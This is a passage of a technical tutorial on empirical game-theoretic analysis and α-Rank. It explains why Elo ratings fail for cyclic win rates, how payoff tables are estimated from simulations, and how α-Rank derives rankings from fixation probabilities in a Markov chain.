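# Ranking learned strategies with empirical game-theoretic analysis and α-Rank

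## Why agents that play one another are hard to rank

Empirical game-theoretic analysis (EGTA) is a way to study systems that are too complicated to write down as equations and in which several decision-makers affect one another's results, such as auctions, poker games or robot football matches. The analyst picks a set of agents (trained models, programs or prompted language models), runs them against one another in simulation, and treats the average results as the payoff table of a small game, the meta-game. *α-Rank* (Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2019) introduced an algorithm of the same name that turns this table into a ranking. The algorithm models populations that copy successful agents and ranks each agent by how often it would be used in the long run.

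A chess program's results depend on its opponents, whereas a sprinter's time, which is enough to rank sprinters, barely depends on who runs in the next lane. Changing the opponents can therefore change the order of the programs, and in some groups of agents no order from best to worst fits the results. Explaining this precisely requires a few terms from game theory, for which *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024) gives the standard definitions.

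### Games, strategies and equilibria

A *player* is a slot in the game, and Rock-Paper-Scissors has two. A *strategy* is an option available to a player, such as Rock. In a meta-game, each strategy is a whole agent, so choosing a particular Go program is a single choice. A *strategy profile* is one strategy for every player, such as Rock for the first and Paper for the second. A *payoff* is the number a player receives in a profile, which here is −1 for the first player and +1 for the second.

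Rock-Paper-Scissors is *zero-sum* because whatever one player gains, the other loses. A *general-sum* game doesn't have this restriction. For example, two drivers who meet on a narrow road both gain if each keeps to the right, and both lose if they collide. A game is *symmetric* when the players can choose from the same strategies and swapping their choices swaps their payoffs. Rock-Paper-Scissors is symmetric, but a penalty kick is not, because the kicker and the goalkeeper have different roles.

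A *mixed strategy* assigns a probability to each strategy, such as one third each to Rock, Paper and Scissors. A *Nash equilibrium* is a profile, possibly mixed, in which no player can raise its expected payoff by changing strategy alone. If both players of Rock-Paper-Scissors mix evenly, every strategy earns zero on average, so neither player can gain by changing. This is the game's only equilibrium because an opponent can exploit any uneven mix. For example, if one player plays Rock most often, the other can gain by playing Paper.

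### What a single rating loses

Most rankings of game-playing agents use Elo ratings, which Arpad Elo devised for chess. Each agent has a single number as its rating. If one agent is rated d points above another, its predicted chance of winning is 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), so a lead of 100 points gives a predicted 64% chance of winning. After each game the winner takes points from the loser, and takes more if the result was surprising.

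*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) applies Elo to Rock, Paper and Scissors as three competitors. Each beats one rival and loses to the other, so all three get the same rating. Elo therefore predicts an even contest between Paper and Rock, although Paper wins every time. No other set of ratings can predict all three results, because Paper would need a higher rating than Rock, Scissors a higher one than Paper, and Rock a higher one than Scissors, which would put Rock above itself.

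A learned agent rarely beats another in every game, so a cycle with less extreme win rates is a better running example. Among three agents, A beats B in 60% of games, B beats C in 70%, and C beats A in 55%, with no draws.

| Win rate of | against A | against B | against C | average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 45% | 52.5% |
| B | 40% | – | 70% | 55% |
| C | 55% | 30% | – | 42.5% |

Balduzzi and colleagues prove a simple test for whether any Elo ratings can reproduce such a table. Under Elo, the odds in a pairing depend only on the difference between the two agents' ratings. Around a loop of three agents, these differences add up to zero, so the three odds must multiply to exactly 1. In this table, the odds are 60:40, 70:30 and 55:45, or 1.5, 2.33 and 1.22, and their product is about 4.3, so no Elo ratings can reproduce it.

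Even when no Elo ratings fit the results exactly, one can find the ratings that fit best. Balduzzi and colleagues show that in the best fit, each agent's total predicted wins equal its total actual wins. The fit therefore reflects averages and loses the pattern of who beat whom. If every pair plays equally often, the fitted ratings are about +23 for B, +12 for A and −35 for C. B comes first, although A beats it in most of their games. The ratings give A a 48% chance of beating B, B a 58% chance of beating C and C a 43% chance of beating A. Each figure is about 12 percentage points too low, and the ratings favour the wrong agent in two of the three pairings.

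Cycles like this one occur among real programs. In data that Balduzzi and colleagues reanalysed, a version of DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo built on a value network (which estimates who is winning) beat a version built on a policy network (which proposes moves) in 70% of games. The policy version won all its games against Zen, a rival program, and Zen beat the value version in 60% of theirs. Elo ratings again gave the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. *CHSM8* (2026), which presents a chess model of that name, reports a more recent cycle. The rival model Otter narrowly outscored the chess engine Stockfish, which was set to reduced strength. Stockfish took about 65% of the points against CHSM8, and CHSM8 took 56% against Otter.

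A single rating per agent can misrepresent the results even when they contain no cycle. Suppose A beat C in 60% of games instead of losing to it. The three agents would then have an obvious order, but Elo would put A's chance of beating C at nearly 78%, based on A's record against B and B's record against C. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) makes a similar point with players who merely favour certain throws in Rock-Paper-Scissors. According to *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023), real games tend to combine an ordering by general skill with some cyclic component.

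Elo is a reasonable summary when strength is mostly transitive, and people still use it. Kaggle's Game Arena, a platform on which language models play one another, places 39 models on one Elo-style scale across ten games. In *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, Plomecka, Yan and colleagues (2026) note, among other limitations, that this leaderboard assumes a single transitive strength can summarise a model, and that its ratings hold only for the models and games in the pool. Balduzzi and colleagues extended Elo by giving each agent extra coordinates beside its rating. With two extra coordinates, the system picked the right favourite in all three of the Go pairings. This improves forecasts of individual matches but doesn't settle which of the three programs should rank first.

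### Nash equilibrium as a ranking

Another way to rank agents is to find a Nash equilibrium of the table and order them by the probability it gives each one. In the unique equilibrium for A, B and C, each player chooses A with probability 4/7, C with 2/7 and B with 1/7. This ranks the agents A, C, B, whereas Elo ranked them B, A, C.

A larger weight does not mean better results, because all three agents win exactly half their games against the equilibrium mixture. Each agent's weight is proportional to the winning margin between the other two. A has a large weight because B beats C by 40 points (70% against 30%), and B would win more than half its games against a mixture with less A. An equilibrium describes a balance among the agents, and treating its weights as a ranking is a further decision.

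There are also two practical problems, the first of which is computation. In a two-player zero-sum game, linear programming finds an equilibrium in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps is bounded by a fixed power of the input size. (Subtracting 50% from every entry makes a table of win rates zero-sum.) For general-sum games, Chen, Deng and Teng proved in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2007) that finding an equilibrium is "PPAD-complete" even with two players. According to *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), PPAD is roughly the class of search problems whose solutions must exist for the same combinatorial reason that every game has an equilibrium. A complete problem is as hard as any in its class, so a fast general method for finding equilibria would also give fast methods for every other problem in PPAD, and nobody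 has found one.

Settling for an approximate equilibrium helps less than one might hope. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that, with payoffs between 0 and 1, the best known polynomial-time guarantee for two players still allows a player to gain up to about 0.31 by switching strategies. As the number of players grows, the known guarantees approach 1, the largest gain possible. Deng and colleagues prove that, if a conjecture about the hardness of PPAD holds, no fixed guarantee better than 1 is achievable in polynomial time for every number of players.

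All of this concerns the worst case as tables grow. Chen and colleagues cite a result that random two-player games are easy to solve, and a general-sum table for two players and a handful of agents is seldom hard. The other problem, that a game may have several equilibria, appears in even the smallest tables. Wellman and colleagues use the example of two friends who each choose between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert. If both choose Bach, the first friend gets 3 and the second gets 2. If both choose Stravinsky, the first gets 2 and the second gets 3. If they choose different concerts, both get nothing.

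Both friends going to Bach is an equilibrium, and so is both going to Stravinsky. In a third equilibrium, each friend picks their favourite composer with probability 3/5 and expects a payoff of only 1.2, less than either would get from going to the same concert. If the two concerts were trained agents, one equilibrium would rank Bach first, another would rank Stravinsky first, and the third would give a different order for each player. The definition of equilibrium gives no basis for choosing among them. Nash averaging, the ranking method that Balduzzi and colleagues propose, avoids this problem by covering only two-player zero-sum games. In *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) see no solution for general games that is both principled and feasible to compute.

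Biggar and colleagues argue that seven decades of work have not produced an adjustment rule that is easy to compute at every step and reaches an equilibrium in all games from all starting points. They are answering a common claim among economists that players who keep adjusting to one another will eventually reach an equilibrium. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, for example, a population that copies whatever is winning will move from Rock to Paper to Scissors and back to Rock. Omidshafiei and colleagues measure how much time such a population spends in each state.

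### Long-run frequencies

A *Markov chain* is a process that moves among a set of states with fixed probabilities that depend only on the present state. For example, suppose a chess club trains with one of two programs, X and Y, and reconsiders its choice every month. If it is using X, it switches to Y with probability 10%, and if it is using Y, it switches to X with probability 30%.

If the club starts with X, the chance that it is using X is 90% after one month, 84% after two and 80.4% after three. If it starts with Y, the chances of using X are 30%, 48% and 58.8%. Both sequences approach 75%, where a switch from X to Y is as likely as a switch from Y to X, since 10% of 75 equals 30% of 25. The probabilities 75% for X and 25% for Y are the chain's *stationary distribution*. Over many years, they are also the shares of months the club spends with each program.

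The stationary distribution is unique here because the club can switch from either program to the other. If it never left Y, Y would end up with 100%. If it never switched, it would keep its starting program forever, so the long-run shares would depend on that first choice. X's 75% is the share of time the club spends with X, not the share of games X wins against Y. The club's switching habits would produce the same figure even if the two programs had never played each other.

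α-Rank builds a chain whose states are strategy profiles and whose switching probabilities come from the payoff table, and it scores each profile by its stationary frequency. This gives an answer even when the agents form a cycle, but somebody then has to interpret the answer. If one agent holds 40% of the long-run time and another holds 20%, in what sense is the first one better?

Elo ratings also depend on two things settled before the analysis: which agents are in the strategy set and how many simulated games the budget allows. Adding an exact copy of B raises A's average win rate to 55% and lowers B's to 53.3%, so A overtakes B although no agent has changed. *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (Rowland, Omidshafiei and colleagues, 2019) stresses that payoff tables come from noisy simulations and that analysts can seldom run enough of them. If A and C play 100 games, C,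 the true 55% favourite, finishes behind about 13% of the time. When that happens and the other two matchups come out correctly, the cycle disappears from the table and A appears to beat everyone.

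## Building a meta-game from simulations

Researchers began estimating payoff tables from simulated play around 2000. Wellman and colleagues trace the practice to William Walsh's 2001 doctoral thesis, which simulated rule-of-thumb bidding strategies in an auction and looked for equilibria among them. In 2002, Walsh and a group of IBM researchers were the first to argue explicitly for analysing games estimated from simulation. Wellman set out the method in 2006 under the name "empirical game-theoretic analysis". The word "empirical" distinguished it from the usual practice of writing down a game's payoffs and reasoning deductively from them.

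A group at the University of Michigan later used simulated games mainly to reason about equilibria. Others used them to study how populations of learning agents change over time, which led to α-Rank.

### The procedure

An analyst who builds a meta-game goes through the following steps.

1. Fix a simulator, which is a program that takes one agent for each player slot, runs the game once and returns each player's payoff.
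2. Choose the agents to include.
3. List the strategy profiles.
4. Simulate each profile many times.
5. Average each player's payoffs in each profile and enter the averages in a table.
6. Analyse the table as a small game, for example by finding its equilibria or running α-Rank.
7. Check the result against the underlying game, for example by looking for an agent outside the strategy set that would do better.

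The last step often leads back to the second, because an agent that does better is a good candidate for inclusion.

*Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary Dynamics* (Koliou and Vouros, 2025) applies the procedure to a game in which two players colour the blocks of a grid together and lose points when neighbouring blocks match. The agents are 11 neural networks with different styles of play, such as a preference for warm colours or for large blocks. Each pair of styles plays 5,000 games. The networks received extra reward during training for following their preferences, but Koliou and Vouros leave this reward out of the payoff table and count only points awarded by the game's rules. Otherwise, the table would partly have measured how well each network followed its preferences. The analyst therefore has to decide what counts as a payoff before running the simulations.

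### Estimating a payoff

If a player receives payoffs x₁, x₂, …, x_N in N runs of the same profile, the usual estimate of its payoff is the mean, (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_N) / N. The standard error measures how far the mean typically falls from the true average. It equals s/√N, where s is the standard deviation of the payoffs. Halving the standard error therefore takes four times as many runs.

In the running example, suppose a win has payoff 1, a loss has payoff 0, and each pair of agents plays 400 games. A beats B 240 times, B beats C 280 times, and C beats A 220 times. Dividing by 400 gives the payoffs below, shown with their standard errors. For wins and losses, s is √(p(1−p)), where p is the share of games won.

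| Payoff to | against A | against B | against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.600 ± 0.024 | 0.450 ± 0.025 |
| B | 0.400 ± 0.024 | 0.5 | 0.700 ± 0.023 |
| C | 0.550 ± 0.025 | 0.300 ± 0.023 | 0.5 |

The 0.5 entries need no games, because when an agent plays a copy of itself, one copy wins whenever the other loses. The counts here match the true win rates exactly, which real counts would rarely do. C's result against A is 0.05, or two standard errors, above an even score. With only 100 games, the standard error would be 0.05, as large as the lead, which is why C so often finishes behind in a match of that length. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 would take about 2,500 games.

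All of this assumes that the runs are independent. Two programs with no randomness will replay the same game 400 times, and the analyst learns no more than from one game. To get independent runs, the analyst has to vary something, such as the opening position.

When each run takes a lot of computing time, an analyst can also get more information from the runs already completed. Wellman and colleagues describe a simulated supply-chain competition, part of a series of contests for trading programs, where one run took seven hours of processor time. Whatever their strategy, agents earned more when customers happened to want more computers. The researchers fitted a line relating payoff to demand and used it to adjust each average payoff for chance differences in demand. This technique, which statisticians call control variates, cut the number of runs they needed by up to half. Similar corrections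 for luck have helped poker researchers tell apart programs of nearly equal strength.

### Counting the profiles

If each of K players can choose any of n agents, there are n^K profiles. Three agents in a two-player game make nine. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz et al., 2026) compares 16 search algorithms. With 16 agents, a four-player game has 65,536 profiles. At one second per run and 1,000 runs per profile, simulating them all in sequence would take about two years.

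Often, however, the seats are interchangeable. A profile with agents P, P, Q and R is then the same as one with Q, P, R and P, because only the number of players using each agent matters. The number of distinct profiles is C(n+K−1, K), the number of ways to pick K items from n kinds when repeats are allowed and order doesn't matter. For 16 agents and four players, this is C(19, 4) = 3,876, which cuts the two years to about 45 days. A game with a first-move advantage doesn't have interchangeable seats, but rotating the agents through the seats and averaging the results has the same effect.

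Seats may also be interchangeable only within a team or role. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) tests language models in team games where only team-mates are interchangeable. With three players per team and three actions each, a team has 27 ordered combinations of actions but only 10 distinct counts of how many players choose each action, so the table shrinks from 27×27 to 10×10.

Walsh and his co-authors introduced a format for such counts, the *heuristic payoff table*. "Heuristic" refers to the rule-of-thumb strategies in their simulations. Each row lists how many players use each strategy and the average payoff to a player using it. Wellman and colleagues give an example with three bidders and three goods sold one after another. The highest bidder wins each good and pays its own bid. Before each sale, a bidder works out how much the good would add to the value of what it has already won, and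 bids 30%, 50% or 70% of that amount. These percentages are the three strategies, and the payoffs in each row are averages over 10,000 simulated auctions.

| Bidders at 30% | Payoff to each | Bidders at 50% | Payoff to each | Bidders at 70% | Payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51.5 | 0 | – | 0 | – |
| 2 | 44.7 | 1 | 44.2 | 0 | – |
| 2 | 39.8 | 0 | – | 1 | 28.9 |
| 1 | 36.9 | 2 | 40.9 | 0 | – |
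| 1 | 32.0 | 1 | 37.6 | 1 | 27.0 |
| 1 | 28.0 | 0 | – | 2 | 25.6 |
| 0 | – | 3 | 36.8 | 0 | – |
| 0 | – | 2 | 33.3 | 1 | 25.6 |
| 0 | – | 1 | 29.9 | 2 | 23.9 |
| 0 | – | 0 | – | 3 | 22.0 |

These ten rows contain all the information in the full table of 27 profiles. If all three bid 30%, each earns 51.5, and a bidder who alone switched to 50% would earn 44.2, so this profile is an equilibrium. The table also determines expected payoffs against mixed strategies. If each of the other two bidders tosses a coin to choose between 30% and 50%, a bidder at 30% faces two bidders at 30% a quarter of the time, one of each half the time, and two at 50% a quarter of the time. Its expected payoff is 0.25 × 51.5 + 0.5 × 44.7 + 0.25 × 36.9, or about 44.5, compared with 40.7 for a bidder at 50%.

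Wellman and colleagues point out that everyone bidding 30% is the only equilibrium without mixing. That conclusion depends on a very small difference. If all three bid 50%, each earns 36.8, and a bidder who moved to 30% would earn 36.9. If the payoff in a single auction had a standard deviation of 10, an average over 10,000 auctions would have a standard error of 0.1, as large as the difference itself. Even with this many runs, sampling error might conceal a second equilibrium at 50%.

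The format helps most when there are many players and few strategies. Walsh and the IBM group studied games with three strategies and up to 20 players. With 20 players, such a game has about 3.5 billion ordered profiles but only 231 distinct rows. The format helps much less when both numbers are large, and a ten-player game with ten strategies still needs 92,378 rows.

### Shrinking the game further

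*Player reduction* approximates a game with many players by one with few. For example, a market of 216 interchangeable traders, each choosing among three strategies, has 23,653 distinct profiles. *Hierarchical reduction* could replace it with a six-player game in which each player controls 36 traders, which leaves 28 profiles. But when a player in the small game switches strategy, 36 traders switch together, so the small game's payoff table doesn't show what a single trader could gain by switching alone. An equilibrium of the small game may therefore not be an equilibrium of the market.

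*Deviation-preserving reduction* avoids this problem. Each player in the small game controls one trader and treats each of the five other players as 43 of the remaining 215 traders. To find the payoff of strategy X when the others choose X, X, Y, Y and Z, the analyst simulates the full market with one trader on X and the other 215 split into 86 on X, 86 on Y and 43 on Z. Three strategies require 63 profiles of the full market. Everyone playing X is an equilibrium of the small game if and only if it is an equilibrium of the full market.

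Other results are not guaranteed to carry over, and in the worst case the approximation can be arbitrarily bad. It has been more accurate in practice. Wellman and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which Erik Brinkman reduced financial markets with up to 216 agents to games with four or six players. Brinkman checked the solutions in the full markets and found that the error from the reduction was small compared with the variability of the models themselves.

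Another way to save simulations is to predict some entries from others. In the auction example, Wellman and colleagues add a strategy of bidding 40% and estimate its payoffs by averaging those for 30% and 50%. When the other two bidders bid 30%, the estimated payoff for bidding 40% is 47.9, whereas the simulated payoff is 50.5. Bidding 30% remains an equilibrium either way, but the predicted loss from switching to 40% is 3.7, well above the simulated loss of 1.0. This interpolation is possible because the strategies differ only in one number. Two separately trained Go programs have no obvious average, so for such agents an analyst would need other evidence of which ones behave alike.

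### Three gaps between the meta-game and reality

A meta-game can be misleading because its simulator is inaccurate, its strategy set omits important agents, or its payoffs are averages over a limited number of runs, and each of these problems has a different remedy.

A simulator is itself a model. This hardly matters for chess, since a program can implement the rules exactly. But an auction simulator has to assume how much the bidders value the goods. If real bidders value them differently, more runs will make the results more precise without correcting the error. The analyst needs evidence from outside the simulator, such as records of real auctions, to find such an error.

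The strategy set, here the programs A, B and C, is always a small part of what players could do. A player might open like A and finish like B, but the meta-game doesn't include this hybrid unless the analyst adds it as a fourth agent. New agents can come from people or from automatic training.

Running more simulations reliably reduces only the error in the payoffs. *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games* (Areyan Viqueira, Cousins and colleagues, 2019) proves how this error affects equilibria. If every entry in the table is within ε of its true value, a player's estimated gain from switching can be off by up to 2ε, because it is the difference between two entries and one may be too high while the other is too low. So in the estimated table, no player can gain more than 2ε by leaving a true equilibrium. Conversely, if no player can gain more than 2ε by switching in the estimated table,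 none can truly gain more than 4ε. With win rates accurate to 2 percentage points, these margins are 4 and 8 points. Statistical bounds give a number of runs that achieves a chosen ε with high probability.

The guarantee covers only switches to agents already in the table. Adding agents widens its coverage but, with a fixed simulation budget, leaves fewer runs for each profile. The running example used 1,200 games, or 400 for each of three pairings. With 16 agents there are 120 pairings, so the same budget allows ten games each, and the standard error for evenly matched agents rises from 2.5 percentage points to nearly 16.

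### Regret

The last step of the procedure needs a measure of how far a result is from being an equilibrium of the underlying game. A player's *regret* in a profile is the most it could gain by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. In symbols, player i's regret in profile s is

max over s′ of uᵢ(s′, s₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(s),

where uᵢ is the player's expected payoff, s₋ᵢ is what the other players do in s, and s′ is any strategy that player i could use instead. The regret of the whole profile is the largest regret of any player. It is zero exactly when the profile is a Nash equilibrium.

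A profile's regret depends on which strategies s′ can range over. In a meta-game, these are only the agents in the strategy set, while in the underlying game they are every possible way to play, including programs nobody has written. Because the maximum is taken over a larger set, a profile's regret in the underlying game is at least its regret in the meta-game and may be much greater.

The running example's equilibrium (4/7 A, 1/7 B and 2/7 C) has zero regret in the meta-game. Suppose somebody trains an agent D that beats A in 64% of games and breaks even with B and C. Against the equilibrium mixture, D wins 4/7 × 64% + 1/7 × 50% + 2/7 × 50% = 58% of its games. The mixture's regret in the underlying game is therefore at least 8 percentage points. If D had won only 45%, the analyst would have learned that D doesn't beat the mixture, but other untested agents still might. Testing more agents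 can raise the known lower bound on regret but can't reduce it.

This is strictly true only for exact payoffs. When payoffs are estimated, the best of many candidate replacements may look best partly by luck, so the measured regret can be too high. Wellman and colleagues describe how to gauge this uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means drawing repeatedly from the recorded payoffs to build alternative versions of the table. In a two-bidder auction with 20 runs per profile, they computed an equilibrium of the estimated table and found that its regret averaged 0.24 across 50 resampled tables. The game was simple enough to work out the true payoffs, which gave a regret of only 0.01. Both figures cover only switches between the same two bidding strategies, and resampling cannot show what an untried strategy would gain.

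In some small games a computer can find the best possible reply exactly, so the analyst can calculate regret itself instead of a lower bound. Li and colleagues do this for two simplified forms of poker and for liar's dice. In larger games the analyst has to search, but usually doesn't have to simulate every profile. In a four-player game with 16 agents, measuring a profile's regret within the meta-game requires simulating that profile and the 60 others that differ from it by one player's choice. Minimum-regret-first search repeatedly takes the profile with the smallest regret found so far and simulates an untried switch from it. According to Wellman and colleagues, it usually confirms a profile with low regret after simulating a small fraction of the table. Basic α-Rank can't use this shortcut because its long-run frequencies depend on the switches available in every profile.

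Adding a strategy to a meta-game can move its solution further from an equilibrium of the underlying game. Wellman and colleagues give an example with four strategies. Strategies 1, 2 and 3 always receive a payoff equal to their own number. Strategy 4 receives 4 against strategy 1, 6 against 2, 8 against 3 and 4 against itself. If the analyst starts with strategy 1 alone, the solution is for both players to use it, and either could gain 3 by switching to strategy 4. Adding strategy 2 moves the solution to both playing 2, which raises the gain from switching to 4. Adding strategy 3 raises it to 5. Regret falls to zero only when the analyst includes strategy 4.

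In a survey published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in February 2025, Wellman and colleagues conclude that theory offers no strong link between the solutions of a restricted game and those of the full game, except in the limit. Confidence in a meta-game therefore generally rests on experiment, which in practice means trying hard to find agents that overturn its conclusions. A result deserves more trust if it has survived a serious search for such agents.

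Regret can also score single agents. An agent's *NE-regret* is how much less it earns than its equilibrium strategy would when the other players follow the equilibrium. Wellman and colleagues note that Nash averaging amounts to ranking by NE-regret, with a rule for choosing among several equilibria. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026), a study of strategies for repeated games, reports NE-regret alongside a *uniform score*, the average payoff against an opponent drawn at random from the strategy set. In the running example, the uniform score ranks B first, but all three agents tie with an NE-regret of zero because each wins exactly half its games against the equilibrium mixture.

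## The α-Rank calculation, step by step

For the three agents in the running example, Elo gives the order B, A, C, the equilibrium weights give A, C, B, and NE-regret gives a tie. α-Rank uses the same payoff table but scores the agents with a model of imitation. It calculates the chance that each agent would displace another in an imaginary population, combines these chances into a Markov chain, and takes the scores from the chain's stationary distribution. This requires no further simulated games.

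### Populations that copy

Omidshafiei and colleagues imagine one population of m individuals for each player slot. A penalty kick, for example, would have a population of kickers and a population of goalkeepers. Each individual uses one agent from the strategy set and plays against individuals drawn at random from the other populations. An individual's *fitness* is its expected payoff in these games.

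At each step, the model draws two individuals from the same population. The first compares its fitness f₁ with the second's fitness f₂ and copies the second's agent with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−α(f₂ − f₁))).

This is the logistic function, which physicists call the Fermi function. If the two individuals are equally fit, the chance of copying is 50%. If the second is fitter by 0.2, the chance is 50.5% when α is 0.1 and 88% when α is 10. The ranking intensity α sets how closely copying follows payoffs. At α = 0, the chance is 50% whatever the payoffs, and at very high α, individuals almost always copy a fitter individual and almost never copy a less fit one.

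Copying alone can't bring back an agent that no individual uses anymore, so the model adds *mutation*. Very rarely, an individual switches to an agent picked at random from the strategy set.

### Why rare mutation leaves only uniform populations

A full description of such a population would list how many individuals use each agent. With 50 individuals and three agents, there are 1,326 possible combinations, and the number grows quickly. *Finite-population evolution with rare mutations in asymmetric games* (Veller and Hayward, 2015) gives a figure of about three million for two populations of 20 individuals with four strategies each. Finding the long-run frequencies would mean solving about that many equations.

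Fudenberg and Imhof (2006), in *Imitation Processes with Small Mutations*, proved a result that makes most of these states irrelevant. Without mutation, a population in which everybody uses A stays that way, because there is nobody else to copy. In a mixed population, chance copying eventually eliminates all but one strategy. If each individual mutates with a small probability ε, the population spends a share of its time proportional to ε with two strategies present, a much smaller share with three or more, and the rest with everybody using the same strategy. As ε approaches zero, each mutant strategy either takes over or disappears before the next one arrives.

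The long-run frequencies then approach those of a much smaller Markov chain whose only states are the uniform populations. The probability of moving from "everyone uses X" to "everyone uses Y" is the chance that a single user of Y appears, multiplied by the chance that Y then takes over. *Comment on "Imitation processes with small mutations"* (McAvoy, 2015) gives another proof and extends the result to a wider class of imitation processes.

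The answer still depends on the size of the population and on which mutations are most common. In one of Fudenberg and Imhof's examples, which uses a different copying rule, a population of 10 spends 72%, 6% and 22% of its time at the three strategies, while a population of 50 spends 8%, 0% and 92%. When users of the second strategy mutate a hundred times less often than the others, the population of 10 spends 87% of its time at that strategy instead of 6%. α-Rank fixes the mutation rates by making every possible switch equally likely, but the analyst has to choose the population size, m. Omidshafiei and colleagues use m = 50 in their worked examples.

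Veller and Hayward extended the theorem to games with one population per player slot, which reduces their three million states to 16. They also noticed that while a newcomer spreads through one population, all the others are uniform, because no other mutation occurs in the meantime. The newcomer and the incumbents therefore face the same opponents, and the difference between their payoffs stays constant however far the newcomer has spread. This simplifies the next step.

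### The chance that a newcomer takes over

Suppose one individual in a population of m switches to a new agent whose payoff is higher than the incumbent's by d, which may be negative. The *fixation probability* ρ is the chance that the whole population ends up using the new agent. This can happen through luck alone. *Moran Process*, a textbook chapter on a similar model, gives the example of a student who starts citing a new preprint in a reading group where everyone else cites the standard textbook.

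When i individuals use the new agent, the number of users rises by one if the model draws an incumbent first and a newcomer second, and the incumbent copies. The probability of this is

i(m − i) / (m(m − 1)) × 1 / (1 + e^(−αd)).

The number falls by one if the draw comes out in the opposite order and the newcomer copies the incumbent, which has probability

i(m − i) / (m(m − 1)) × 1 / (1 + e^(αd)).

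Dividing the second expression by the first gives r = e^(−αd). The value of i cancels out, so the odds of a step down against a step up are the same whether one individual uses the new agent or 49 do. The number of users therefore changes like the fortune of a gambler who bets one coin at a time at fixed odds and stops at zero or m coins.

Let hᵢ be the chance of a takeover when i individuals use the new agent. Among the steps that change anything, a fraction 1/(1 + r) go up and r/(1 + r) go down, so

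hᵢ = (hᵢ₊₁ + r·hᵢ₋₁) / (1 + r), or equivalently hᵢ₊₁ − hᵢ = r(hᵢ − hᵢ₋₁).

Each extra user therefore adds r times as much to the chance of a takeover as the one before. Since h₀ = 0 and h₁ = ρ, the successive additions are ρ, ρr, ρr² and so on up to ρr^(m−1). They must add up to hₘ = 1, which means that ρ(1 + r + r² + … + r^(m−1)) = 1. Summing the series gives

ρ = (1 − e^(−αd)) / (1 − e^(−mαd)).

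For a tie, d = 0 and r = 1, so the m additions are equal and ρ = 1/m. The table shows the result for a population of 50.

| Payoff gain d | α = 0.1 | α = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| +0.2 | 3.1% | 86.5% |
| 0 | 2% | 2% |
| −0.2 | 1.2% | about 2 × 10⁻⁴¹ % |

At α = 10, a better newcomer still fails about one time in seven, nearly always because it switches back while it has few or no imitators. A worse newcomer would need a long run of unlikely steps to take over. The formula implies that a newcomer with a payoff advantage of d is e^((m−1)αd) times as likely to take over as one with an equal disadvantage, so increasing the population size m has much the same effect on this ratio as increasing α.

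### From takeovers to a ranking

The states of α-Rank's Markov chain are the strategy profiles, each meaning that every population is uniform and uses the agent named in the profile. From any profile, one population at a time can switch to another agent. If player slot k has nₖ agents to choose from, there are Σ(nₖ − 1) possible switches, and η is one divided by this number. The transition probabilities are:

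- η × ρ from profile s to a profile that differs from s in one player's agent, where d in the formula for ρ is that player's payoff in the new profile minus its payoff in s
- 0 to a profile that differs in two or more players' agents
- whatever remains, so that the row adds up to 1, for staying at s

Most entries in the matrix are therefore zero. A six-player game with four agents per slot has 4,096 profiles but only 18 switches from each, so more than 99.5% of the entries are zero.

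At any finite α, every fixation probability is positive, however small, so the chain can get from any profile to any other and has a single stationary distribution π. It satisfies πC = π, where C is the transition matrix, so the flow into each profile equals the flow out of it. α-Rank orders the profiles by π and reports π as the score. Changing η affects how fast the chain moves but not the long-run frequencies.

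The example of two friends choosing between concerts shows how this works with two populations. In the long run, the chain spends almost half its time with both populations at Bach and almost half with both at Stravinsky. Omidshafiei and colleagues analyse a game with the same payoffs and note that, as α rises, the profile where each player attends the other's favourite disappears faster than the one where each attends their own, because a player gains 3 by leaving the first profile and only 2 by leaving the second.

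These scores are for whole profiles. An agent's score in a given slot is the sum of the frequencies of all the profiles that use it in that slot. For three-player Kuhn poker, a very small card game, Omidshafiei and colleagues rank 64 profiles of agents, which are numbered 0 to 3 by how many rounds of training they had received. The top profile, (2, 3, 3), accounts for 22% of the time. Adding up the 12 profiles they list, which cover 84% of the time, gives agents 2 and 3 about 40% each in the first slot, so the top profile alone doesn't show that agent 2 is the best choice for the first player. In the third slot, agent 3 has at least 74%.

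### The single-population version

A symmetric two-player game needs only one population. The states are the n agents, η is 1/(n − 1), and π gives each agent's score directly. Omidshafiei and colleagues use this version for Go, chess and simulated football.

With one population, however, newcomers meet one another more often as they spread, so their average payoff may change during the takeover. Veller and Hayward note that fixation probabilities then usually have no convenient formula. Omidshafiei and colleagues avoid the problem by letting the two individuals drawn at each step play each other and compare the results. The gain for a newcomer using τ among incumbents using σ is

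d = M(τ, σ) − M(σ, τ),

where M(τ, σ) is the payoff to τ against σ. In the running example, A gets 0.6 against B and B gets 0.4 against A, so d is 0.2. In the two-population version, a switch from B to A against an opponent that stays with B would gain only 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. The same α therefore doesn't mean quite the same thing in the two versions.

This choice has a drawback in games that are not zero-sum, because the calculation never uses an agent's payoff against a copy of itself. Suppose two copies of X earn 10 each by cooperating, two copies of Y earn 1 each, and X and Y earn nothing when they play each other. The single-population version compares only the payoffs X and Y earn against each other, which are equal, so each gets a score of one half at every α. The two-population version also uses the payoffs between copies, and with m = 50 and α = 0.1 its process spends almost all its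 time at the profile (X, X).

### The running example

With one population of 50, the gains are 0.2 when A replaces B, 0.4 when B replaces C, and 0.1 when C replaces A. At α = 10, the corresponding fixation probabilities are

- A replacing B: (1 − e^(−2)) / (1 − e^(−100)) = 0.865
- B replacing C: (1 − e^(−4)) / (1 − e^(−200)) = 0.982
- C replacing A: (1 − e^(−1)) / (1 − e^(−50)) = 0.632

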